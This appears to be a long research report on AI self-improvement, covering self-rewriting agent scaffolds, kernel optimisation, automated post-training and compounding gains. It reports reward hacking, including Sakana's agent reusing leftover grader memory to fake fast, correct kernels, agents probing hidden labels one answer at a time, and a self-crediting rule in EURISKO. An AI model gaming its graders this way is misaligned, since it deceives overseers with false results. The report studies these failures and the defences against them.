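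The starting agent reread its full history at every step. Version 85 uses short summaries instead, an important change that made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and left more of the budget for further attempts. If each attempt adds one page, 100 attempts require rereading 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 pages of full history, or about 200 pages with a two-page summary. Version 85 also switches between five strategies instead of always refining the best solution so far.

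Not every change was useful. Version 85 has a rule meant to avoid solutions that scored well by luck, but the rule never changed which solution the agent chose. Srikanth and colleagues say that it is unclear which parts of the agent matter and that its complexity could make it harder to use in a product.

The researchers don't give a total cost. Just testing one agent on ALE-Bench took 100 runs capped at $5 each, or up to $500 in total. They considered further repeats of the whole search prohibitively expensive.

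### Cheating in self-rewriting systems

Self-modifying programs have long found ways to cheat. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) describes EURISKO, a 1981 program that could rewrite its own rules. One rule got a nearly perfect usefulness rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer whenever another rule found something.

AIDE² guards against this by hiding the data used for grading. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best version on the scores the agent could see. A loop without hidden data might have accepted them.

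Srikanth and colleagues measured cheating on unfamiliar tasks by having the agents speed up kernels, then putting each kernel into a real training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of its speed-up in real use. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 32% (12 of 38) for version 85. The production agent's rate was 39%.

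This is encouraging because nothing in the loop rewarded honesty directly. But an agent could also write a kernel that works badly in real use by mistake, so it's hard to say how much of the change concerns cheating. One plausible cause of the change is that version 85 includes a reminder in every coding prompt that hidden data will decide the score. In another case, a scoring script crashed whenever a single test failed, and the outer agent repaired it instead of exploiting it.

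### Better at improving, or only at the benchmark

The outer agent in AIDE² stayed the same throughout, so the seven improvements are repeated gains rather than recursive ones. A recursive gain would require the new agent to be better at improving agents. Testing this means giving an old and a new improver the same starting agent and budget, then comparing the agents they produce.

The Darwin Gödel Machine included a test close to this, a control run that reproduced the approach of ADAS. The original agent made all the modifications, and the gains in that run tapered off quickly. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at modifying agents, at least when the task was coding. But modifying an agent is itself a coding task, so the two skills would naturally improve together. Even so, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that an agent's coding score is a poor guide to its potential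 for self-improvement, and instead judges each agent by how well its descendants do.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, separated the two skills more fully. Their agents have one part that does the task and another that modifies the agent, and the second part can rewrite itself. They let these agents develop on reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. They then froze the modifying part and gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The measure is

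improvement = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent

The median improvement was 0 for both the original modifier and modifiers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks. It was 0.63 for the modifiers that could rewrite themselves. Moving only the modifying part to the new task gave 0.62, compared with 0.10 for moving only the part that does the task. The modifiers had added general methods, such as keeping a record of which versions did well and why.

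This is the best evidence that a scaffold can become better at improving scaffolds. But the starting agents scored zero partly because they gave answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing that. The advantage also shrank over time. After all the agents had been able to rewrite themselves for 200 rounds, those with the experienced modifier reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experienced modifier may have helped early on without raising the agents' final scores.

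Weco ran a similar comparison, which it calls the ignition test. Version 47 and the production agent each served as the outer agent in three runs of 50 steps, and all six runs started by rewriting version 47. The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 as the outer agent and 0.782 with the production agent. Version 47 got close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the production agent in about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs per agent too few to draw a conclusion.

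Version 47 beat the production agent on three of the four outside benchmarks, but nobody has shown that it is better at improving agents. If the difference in speed held up, it would be a real recursive gain, though only in reaching the same level sooner.

### Models trained to write notes

A scaffold can also change while an agent works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which modifies its own tools as it fixes software. A simpler method is for the agent to keep notes on what went wrong and read them before the next attempt, but how much the notes help depends on how well the model writes them.

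In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write better notes. The model attempts a task, reflects on the attempt and edits a short list of tips, called a playbook. It then makes a new attempt with the edited playbook. The score of that attempt is the reward for the edit, so nobody has to judge whether the tips look sensible.

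Without this training, the notes helped little. On a set of software problems, an untrained model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.146 with three separate attempts and 0.180 when it took notes between them. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised these scores to 0.245 and 0.260. The model trained to write notes scored 0.340.

Kim and colleagues also ran the trained models without their notes, to separate the value of the notes from general improvement. The score on the software problems fell by 0.09, to about the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the notes accounted for nearly all of the advantage over that method. On short programming exercises, a smaller model scored 0.987 with its notes and 0.977 without them, so it had mostly become better at the exercises themselves. In a code-guessing game, the benefit of the notes disappeared after the third attempt.

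Writing useful notes therefore seems to be a narrow skill that a model can learn from results alone. But each playbook covers only one task, and the system starts every new task with an empty one. The experiment doesn't show that a model can build up general knowledge this way over months of work.

### The ceiling set by fixed weights

A scaffold can help a model use its abilities more fully, but it can't make up for an ability the model lacks. Tools can supply missing facts, but repeated attempts help only if some of them succeed, as with sharpening. Zhang and colleagues accept that the Darwin Gödel Machine has this limit and suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code, which would make it an agent that trains models.

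Weco's results may show such a ceiling. The main run ended at 0.778, and the two groups in the ignition test averaged 0.780 and 0.782. The scores may be this close because the scaffold was already getting nearly everything it could from Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks, the budget or the outer agent's failure to find better changes could also explain it.

The check can also limit improvement, as it did in loops that generate training data. In the main experiments described here, people chose the tasks and the scoring rules, although AIDE² repaired one faulty scoring script. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) presents an alternative, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which improves the evaluators along with the agents.

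### What happens when a stronger model arrives

The scaffold improvements found by the Darwin Gödel Machine also helped newer models, although improvements that only make up for a model's weaknesses might become useless when a better model comes out. Zhang and colleagues put newer models into the original scaffold and into the best one from the SWE-bench run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than with the older model used in the search, so a stronger model can sometimes make better use of the same tools. With o3-mini, the score rose only from 23.0% to 33.0%.

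The results in AIDE² are more mixed. Version 85 beat the starting agent on contest programming with all three models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On machine learning contests, however, Fable 5, the strongest of the three, did about equally well with either scaffold.

When an old scaffold stops helping, its developer can run the search again with the new model, which may also propose better changes. Whoever trains that model still determines the best performance any scaffold can get from it.

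## Models that speed up kernels and training code

A faster kernel lets a developer train or run the same model in fewer chip-hours and use the saved hours for something else, whereas a better scaffold improves the results from a model without changing its weights.

### Why kernels suit a model

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers into a third. An AI chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one close to its arithmetic units. The kernel therefore divides the tables into tiles, loads a few tiles into the fast memory and does as much work on them as it can before fetching more. If both tables have n rows and n columns, and the tiles have t rows and t columns, the kernel has to fetch about

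2n³ / t

numbers in total. Doubling t halves the fetching, until the tiles no longer fit in the fast memory. In practice the best tiles depend on the shape of the tables, the shapes that the arithmetic units handle best, the operations that run before and after, and the habits of the compiler. An engineer who understands all of this still has to try many versions.

A model can try them too, because a computer can check whether a new kernel is correct and how fast it is. The computer runs the new kernel and a trusted slow version on the same random inputs, compares the results and times them. The comparison has to allow a small error, because computers round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Apart from deciding how much error to allow, the check needs no judgement, and it is usually quick.

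The check can also show why a kernel failed. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes a system that gives the model any error messages and reports whether its kernel compiled, whether the results were correct and how long it ran. A low score alone would not show which of these was the problem.

### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented case at a leading developer is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its search:

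1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.
2. The system picks an earlier version from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with other good versions and their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits. The faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies most of the ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
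4. The system runs the edited program on easy tests first and drops it if it does badly. Survivors go on to harder tests.
5. The new version joins the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

FunSearch, Google DeepMind's earlier system of this kind, needed millions of samples from a small model and got no benefit from a larger one. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better with stronger models. In tests on a mathematical problem, AlphaEvolve did worse when it used only a small model or when every prompt started again from the original program. So the model's ability still matters in this kind of search, even when the check is perfect.

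Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel that helps train Gemini. They let it change only the rule that chooses the tiles, the blocks into which the kernel divides the matrices, so no proposal could alter what the kernel calculates. They collected the matrix shapes that Google's engineers use, then used half of them to develop the rule and the other half to test whether it worked generally. They scored each proposal by the kernel's running time on real chips.

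The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding the rule took days of automated experiments. Novikov and colleagues say the same work used to take engineers several months, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it took them weeks. Google put the rule into use, so Gemini slightly sped up its own training.

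### How 23% becomes 1%

The saving shrinks because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If it takes a share f of the total and becomes s times as fast, the share of the total time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the kernel's running time falls by 1 − 1/1.23, or about 19%. For the total to fall by 1%, f must be 0.01/0.19, or about 5%.

A "23% speedup" could also mean that the running time fell by 23%, in which case the kernel's share would be about 4%. The rounding of the 1% figure matters more. If the exact value is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the share could be from 3% to 8%. The 23% is also an average over many table shapes, and the shapes that take up most of the training time may have gained more or less than that.

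On the central estimate, cutting a kernel's running time to zero would shorten training by only about 5%. To save much more, a model has to improve many kernels or find savings elsewhere in the system. AlphaEvolve, for example, found a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. It also made one version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step of a Transformer, 32% faster, and the code around it 15% faster. That version is used for running a trained model rather than for training one.

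Halving the training time would take about 69 separate savings of 1%. A search that runs for days with little supervision could plausibly find quite a few, but each one has to come from a part of the system that earlier searches haven't tuned.

Some gains outside Google have been much larger. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published in May, reports that the payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models while also improving the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, got roughly a fourfold speedup in training and running models of the forces between atoms. Google DeepMind chose these examples and sells the service, but they do suggest that most organisations' training code has more room for speedup than Gemini's, as one would expect given how much Google spends on training.

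*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a similar search at Meta. In one case study on production workloads, its kernels ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before, and no tested configuration became slower. The speedup came from merging a matrix multiplication with the step that follows it. Human experts might well have thought of the merger, but they would have needed weeks of trial and error to find the tile sizes that made the merged kernel faster, while the search took hours.

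### Anthropic's test on a small training program

Anthropic regularly tests how much Claude can speed up a whole program for training a small model, rather than one kernel. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

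The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 has newer results for the training test and results for a separate kernel-writing task. By then, Anthropic had added a harder version of the training test that starts from already optimised code.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Human effort, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small training program (average) | 51× | 70× | 69× | 4× in 4–8 hours |
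| The same, from optimised code (average) | Not given | 8× | 14× | 4× in 4–8 hours |
| Kernel task (best result) | 372× | 431× | 449× | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours |

These numbers differ so much from Google's 23% mainly because they depend on how slow the starting code was. Anthropic says this too, and warns against reading them as real-world training speedups. The human results on the kernel task follow the same pattern: a person goes from 4× to 200× with seven more hours of work, but the next 32 hours only raise that to 300×. The early gains come from fixing problems that nobody would have left in a serious training program.

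The gap between 4× and 52× also depends on how it is measured. Someone who reaches 4× has removed 75% of the original running time, and Mythos Preview removed 98%. But a developer who keeps the chips busy cares about how many runs fit into a day, and 52× allows 13 times as many as 4×.

The comparisons between models, and between models and people, are more informative than the speedup multiples. In 11 months, models went from achieving less than a day of human work to achieving far more, which is a very large change. In the harder version, Opus 5 found another 14× speedup in code that had already been optimised, so optimised code can still have a lot of room for improvement.

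A small program leaves out much of what makes frontier training difficult. A large run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which spend part of their time exchanging data or waiting for the slowest chip to finish. Some shortcuts, such as rounding numbers more coarsely, can look harmless in a short run but destabilise a long one. Checking for that may take an expensive trial, so work on large training runs lacks some of the fast, cheap feedback that makes kernels such a good target. Engineers at leading companies have also usually found the easy speedups already.

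Anthropic's experience fits this. In the system card that reports the 69× result, Anthropic estimates that AI assistance had not yet doubled the overall pace of its AI progress. It describes the help as substantial on specific, well-scoped tasks and concentrated in carrying out engineering work. METR based its view of Mythos 5.2 mainly on its version of the contest to train a small language model quickly, in which Mythos 5.1 did well. But in findings that Anthropic published, METR cautioned that Mythos 5.1's training may have been aimed at tasks like this one.

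### KernelBench and a grader that leaked the answers

The best-known public test of kernel writing is KernelBench, which Anne Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 250 tasks, ranging from single operations to whole model architectures. In each task, the model must write a faster equivalent of a program written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new kernel is both correct and more than p times as fast as the original. With p = 1, a correct but slower kernel does not count. The best models of early 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks with a single try, far from the results in the table above.

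Scores like this are reliable only if the program that checks the kernels is reliable. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia's chips, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code. People outside the company who tried the kernels soon found that some of the most impressive ones didn't do the required computation. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in how the grader handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

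The trick seems to have worked roughly like this. The grader ran the trusted version first, and the correct answer stayed in the chip's memory. When the new kernel allocated memory for its own answer, it received the same block. It could then return what was already there with almost no computation, and the grader would record a correct answer and a very short runtime.

This could happen without anyone intending it, because the search kept whatever scored well, and a kernel that skips the computation will run faster than any kernel that does it. A faulty grader is therefore more dangerous for kernels than for most tasks. If one candidate in a thousand exploits the flaw, it goes to the top of the database, and the search bases later candidates on it.

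Sakana tightened its grader, said it would revise its results, and later published a benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. A grader can take some simple precautions, such as wiping the memory between runs or running the new kernel first. It can also use fresh inputs of several sizes, so that a kernel can't return a stored answer. It has to wait until the chip has finished before it stops the timer, because a program can send work to a chip and continue before the result is ready.

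Novikov and colleagues avoided most of these problems by limiting what AlphaEvolve could change. With FlashAttention, where it could edit the code itself, they compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. That last step is a good safeguard, but it requires people. A model working alone could perhaps replace it with a machine-checked proof, or test the kernel in a real training program. The AIDE² researchers used the second method to catch kernels that were fast in isolation but crashed or slowed down in real use.

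This kind of cheating limits runaway self-improvement in one way, because a fake kernel doesn't speed up the next training run. A loop that cheats on its own tests therefore stops making progress. But a fake kernel could ruin a successor's training without anyone noticing for a while.

### What the saved computing buys

How much the saved computing helps depends on how the developer spends it.

One option is to train for longer. In the example from Anthropic's scaling policy, more chips and better algorithms together multiply the effective amount of computing by nine in an ordinary year. At that rate, making training m times as efficient is worth

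log m / log 9

of a year's progress. Gemini's 1% comes to less than two days. Doubling the training speed, as Klarna did, would be worth nearly four months, though a company at the frontier is very unlikely to find a saving that large in one place.

The developer can also run more experiments. This may be worth more than longer training if researchers have good ideas they lack the chips to test, but less if they have run out of ideas worth testing. Faster experiments also let researchers complete more rounds of trial and correction before a deadline.

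Finally, making a model cheaper to run lets it make more attempts at each problem. In the earlier example of a model that succeeded 57% of the time with eight tries, halving the cost would pay for 16 tries and raise its success rate to 81%. If a reliable check can pick out the successes, the extra tries help the agent directly, as well as helping with producing training data and with reinforcement learning, where a model has to write huge numbers of attempts. Faster kernels can therefore help with several of the other narrow routes.

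These benefits grow with the number of chips. A 1% saving frees 1,000 chips for a company that has 100,000, but only one for a model that has obtained 100. This route therefore looks more important inside a large AI company, where people are glad to install faster kernels, than for a model trying to improve itself in secret on a rented server.

### Where the hardware stops the gains

No kernel can run faster than its chip can move the numbers and do the arithmetic. Its running time is at least the larger of

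data moved / memory speed and operations / peak arithmetic speed

A kernel that has to read and write 3 gigabytes on a chip that moves 3 terabytes per second needs at least 1 millisecond. If the current version takes 1.25 milliseconds, a rewrite that moves the same data can be at most 1.25 times as fast. This calculation also helps detect cheating, since a kernel reported to finish in a tenth of the minimum time can't have read all its inputs.

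A rewrite can get past the limit by moving less data or doing fewer operations. Merging kernels, as DeepSeek did, reduces data movement. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations, but the savings tend to be small for basic operations. For example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, about 2% fewer than the 49 used by the method that had been the best known for 56 years.

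Further speedups require better chips, and models have begun to help design them. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. This was a modest contribution, because Google's other design software found the same saving independently. By May 2026, Google DeepMind was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next generation of chips. But a chip often takes years to design and then has to be manufactured, so these improvements arrive far more slowly than a new kernel. Anthropic lists chip production and electricity among the things that could hold back AI progress even if models keep getting better at research.

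New chips make easy savings possible again. Kernels tuned for one chip are often slow on the next, and a new model architecture needs kernels that nobody has written yet. A model that can tune kernels in days lets its developer use new hardware well from the start instead of months later. The developer mostly gains time, and this gain recurs with each generation of chips but doesn't grow.

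## How much research skill the narrow routes demand

In most of the experiments so far, the model did one job while people picked the starting data, repaired failed runs and decided which methods to combine. If that surrounding work takes research judgement, a model without it won't make much progress by any narrow route on its own, and premise 2 of the inability argument still stands. In 2026 several groups tested this by giving agents the whole job of post-training.

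### Post-training without people

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, one H100 GPU and 10 hours. The agent has internet access but is given no starter code, training data or settings. It may not train on the test questions, change the grader or submit a different model, and another model checks for cheating. A full test takes 28 runs, one for each combination of four base models and seven benchmarks.

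In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a Gemma model to complete Python functions. The untrained model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a filter to keep out test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete and had nine hours left. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, found a missing file that had stopped the grader from loading the model, then trained again on 30,000. The final model solved 37.3% of the problems. The agent chose data and diagnosed failures, but an experienced engineer would have estimated the training time first.

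*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports later scores and compares a team of agents built for this job with general coding agents. One of the models it uses is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| System | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, asked directly | 7.5% |
| Base models, shown a few examples first | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.7% |
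| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| The developers' own tuned models | 51.1% |

The best agent closed about 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions in March, and 72% by November. This is fast progress, but these figures overstate how close agents are to replacing a post-training team, because an agent produces a separate model for each benchmark, while a developer releases one model that has to do everything. That difference helps explain how GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a Gemma model's score for calling software functions to 89%, when Google's own version scored 67%. Some of the gain also comes from learning the expected format, since a few examples in the prompt take the base models from 7.5% to 18.1%. On the other hand, the agents had ten GPU-hours, while official post-training uses thousands.

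*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a broader goal. Ten agents each had six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for their own model calls to post-train the same 30-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia. Their task was to train the strongest model they could, and the instructions named no benchmark. Visitors to a website then typed in questions and voted for the better of two anonymous answers.

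All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap to Nvidia's own tuned version across 12 benchmarks. Voters rated it 1,161 and Nvidia's version 1,182, so Nvidia's would win about 53% of votes between the two. After adjustment for answer length and formatting, they were level. Nvidia's model ran with its reasoning switched off, though, so the comparison understates its ability.

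The agents used similar and rather ordinary recipes. All of them trained their models on public instruction data, and six then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 GPU-hours, yet voters rated its model above two others whose agents had each used about 1,000. Building a competent assistant apparently takes little original research once good datasets and methods are public, but other developers put a lot of skill into making those datasets.

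The agents were less reliable on matters the instructions didn't cover. In a second stage, each agent received the votes on its model and three more days of training. Eight of the ten improved their adjusted rating relative to Nvidia's model, while benchmark scores barely changed. The instructions hadn't mentioned safety, and one model's score on a test of harmful assistance rose from 2.6 to 24.5. A person running the project would probably have checked for such an increase.

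### When people have packaged the skill

Agents doing post-training make some mistakes repeatedly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that leave the end-of-answer marker misconfigured, which produces a model that keeps writing after its answer should end. Others try one training recipe after another without reading the model's wrong answers, or never submit the final model in the right format.

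Much of the knowledge needed to avoid such mistakes can be written down. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turned it into instructions and scripts for an agent. Before preparing data, the agent has to look at how the benchmark presents its questions. It does a small trial run before a large one. After each test, it reads 15 random answers, decides whether the main fault lies in the data, the training or the test setup, and records the attempt in a log.

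The package helped a weaker agent more than a stronger one. In the same scaffold, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on PostTrainBench from 12.1% to 19.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 19.7% to 23.4%. In a different scaffold, GPT-5.4 went from 23.2% to 26.9%. Giving an agent only part of the package could be worse than giving it none. On one base model, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6% with the full package, 26.7% without it, and 20.2% when Yu and colleagues removed just the training scripts.

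TrainExplorer instead gives its agents a searchable library drawn from more than 300 papers, and has them change one part of the training pipeline at a time so that they can tell what made the difference. On one base model, the score fell from 37.8% to 32.5% without the planning stage that uses the library, and to 34.2% when the agents could change several things at once. The agents therefore benefited from having the system impose even a very basic rule of experimental method.

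Training can also put packaged skill into a model's weights. Gao and colleagues recorded frontier models doing post-training on tasks built from research papers. They discarded sessions that contained common mistakes, involved cheating or produced no improvement, then trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the remaining 324. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, compared with 27.8% for GPT-5.5 under the same conditions.

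This result complicates the inability argument. Clymer and colleagues wanted a developer to show that a model still fails after fine-tuning on demonstrations, but here a few hundred demonstrations more than doubled the score. A test of the untuned model would have badly understated what it could do. The AutoTrainess package is also public, so a model on an unmonitored server could download it. Testing an agent without such help measures only what it can do unaided.

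A defender of premise 2 could still say that people supplied the research ability. A packaged agent may stall when it needs a method nobody has written up, but the inability argument holds only if the agent stalls before it does anything dangerous with methods already written up.

### When search replaces the skill

The best-known case of agents succeeding by trying many ideas is Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, in which agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and two human researchers recovered 23%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gives details that make the comparison less one-sided. The two researchers spent their week tuning four existing methods and did not look for new ones. The nine agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. When Anthropic used one of the agents' best methods in production training, performance improved by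 half a point, which was within the noise.

People also helped the agents choose where to look. When each agent started from a different, loosely worded direction, the group improved faster and ended with better results. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own labels. Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether such work needs taste or "just diversity". If diversity is enough, a list of directions can replace much of the judgement.

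They also found that a fixed workflow made their agents worse. This seems to contradict AutoTrainess, but the AutoTrainess rules mostly prevent technical slips, while this workflow set the order of the research and led agents to run full experiments before they had done a quick test of an idea. The finding comes from development runs, not a full experiment.

By contrast, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found that starting agents from a human idea made no difference. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. After an average of 6.4 hours,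 the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people had proposed something.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this comparison as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The agents may also have taken their direction from published research. They began with a shared survey of the literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed one established approach. In a single trial without the survey, they achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%.

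In a smaller study, the same researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could only write training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the best one had about 2,400 examples. The model trained on it scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a weaker model can improve a stronger successor through a single narrow route, at least when a good measure exists. In this case the improvement was in behaviour rather than capability, and the successor had already had some alignment training.

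Search becomes expensive when each trial is a long training run. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach a 27-billion-parameter model to propose changes to other models' architecture and training. They calculated that this would mean scoring 25,600 proposals. At 45 GPU-hours each, the cost is

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

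or more than $16 million. They therefore had a second model predict the result of each proposal from records of real experiments. From time to time they ran some of the highest-rated proposals for real and added the outcomes to the records. Without these updates, the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random, because the model had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated.

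Before training, the proposer's suggestions raised the prediction error of ordinary language models by an average of 7.9 thousandths of a bit per byte of text. After training, which did not include these models, its proposals lowered the error by 17.1 thousandths, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6 Sol. About 39% of its proposals still made the models worse. It beat GPT-6 Sol in only 57% of paired comparisons, and in 52% when GPT-6 Sol could read 300 experimental records, so its advantage came more from the size of its gains than from how often it won.

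Lin and colleagues describe the skill they are training as research judgement, so their system acquires judgement more than it avoids the need for it. This matters for premise 2, which is true only if models without research ability cannot produce that ability. People still designed the loop, chose the tasks and assembled the first proposals.

Where search works, failing a test of judgement is weak evidence of what a model can achieve. The developer would instead have to show that the model can't get enough trials, or that it has no reliable score to search against. A shortage of trials is hard to show when the whole weak-to-strong project cost about $18,000. The lack of a reliable score is a more promising argument, because agents under pressure to raise a score often exploit it. In the weak-to-strong project, some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the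 hidden labels. AIDE² hid its grading data to prevent this kind of exploitation.

### When the skill is still missing

Agents do much worse when they have to change how a model learns. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. An agent gets four hours on one GPU and can use a quick, approximate test. The evaluators then run its code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with a test the agent couldn't consult. A score of 0.1 means no better than the original algorithm, and 1.0 means a perfect result.

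The mean over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, built on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the project worse. The scale is harsh, since a perfect result in one task would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. No human experts took the test. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like settings and running time but left the learning procedure alone. The 122 that changed the learning procedure averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest.

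Some of this weakness may come from too little reasoning effort. When Chi and colleagues increased it, the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. If so, more computing can replace some of the missing skill here too.

Extra computing helps less when there is no score to aim at. In *TASTE*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50%, plus or minus about 5 points. *TASTE* estimates that people would manage 77%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored close to chance. Models had been getting better at choosing the next step in an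 investigation, but these results show no similar progress in judging whole proposals.

Writing proposals is also difficult for them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often picked the same topics and general methods as people, but rarely the same concrete approach. Experts who reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them marked them down most on their chances of success, and ideas that appeared in no human paper did worst.

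Without a reliable score, a loop could also go wrong unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research is hard to supervise, automated work could look convincing but contain errors that both people and agents miss. A model developing its successor in a closed loop would then build on those errors.

The inability argument is strongest here, because current models judge open-ended research poorly and nobody has shown that packaged advice or more attempts can make up for it. But a model that does badly on TASTE can still post-train a successor against fixed tests. A developer who relies on the absence of research judgment for safety would have to argue that this kind of post-training alone can't make the successor dangerous.

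## Whether the gains compound

When a model speeds up one part of AI development, the gain is one-off unless it helps produce the next gain. Simple arithmetic gives the conditions under which such gains would lead to ever-faster progress, and economists have tried to estimate whether AI research meets them.

### The part of the work that stays slow

Amdahl's law, which Lambert's argument about friction relied on, gives the limit for a single round:

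| Share of the work that gets faster | Whole job, if that share is 10 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.11 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

The share of the work a model does usually matters more than how fast it does it. A model that does half of the work a thousand times faster only about doubles the overall pace, while one that does 80% of it ten times faster raises the pace about 3.6 times. This limits the gain from any single narrow route, because each covers a small part of AI development. Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, similarly finds that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks.

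Amdahl's law assumes that the shares of fast and slow work stay fixed and that nobody can replace slow work with more fast work. Neither assumption is quite true. A researcher whose agents run experiments ten times faster may try ten rough ideas instead of thinking hard about one. The share of work that the model speeds up can also rise, as noted earlier, if faster work leads to a better model. The law therefore limits what one model can do at one time, but doesn't limit a series of models.

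### Rounds that shrink

Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes a model 10% better, and each later round gives half the gain of the one before. The gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 20%, or 21% if each round builds on the last. For a first gain g and a ratio k between successive gains, the sum is

g / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. With a ratio of 0.9, the gains add up to 100%, and compounding makes the final model about 2.7 times as good as the first. That is a large improvement, but it still levels off. For growth without limit, the ratio has to be at least 1, so that every round gives at least as much as the last.

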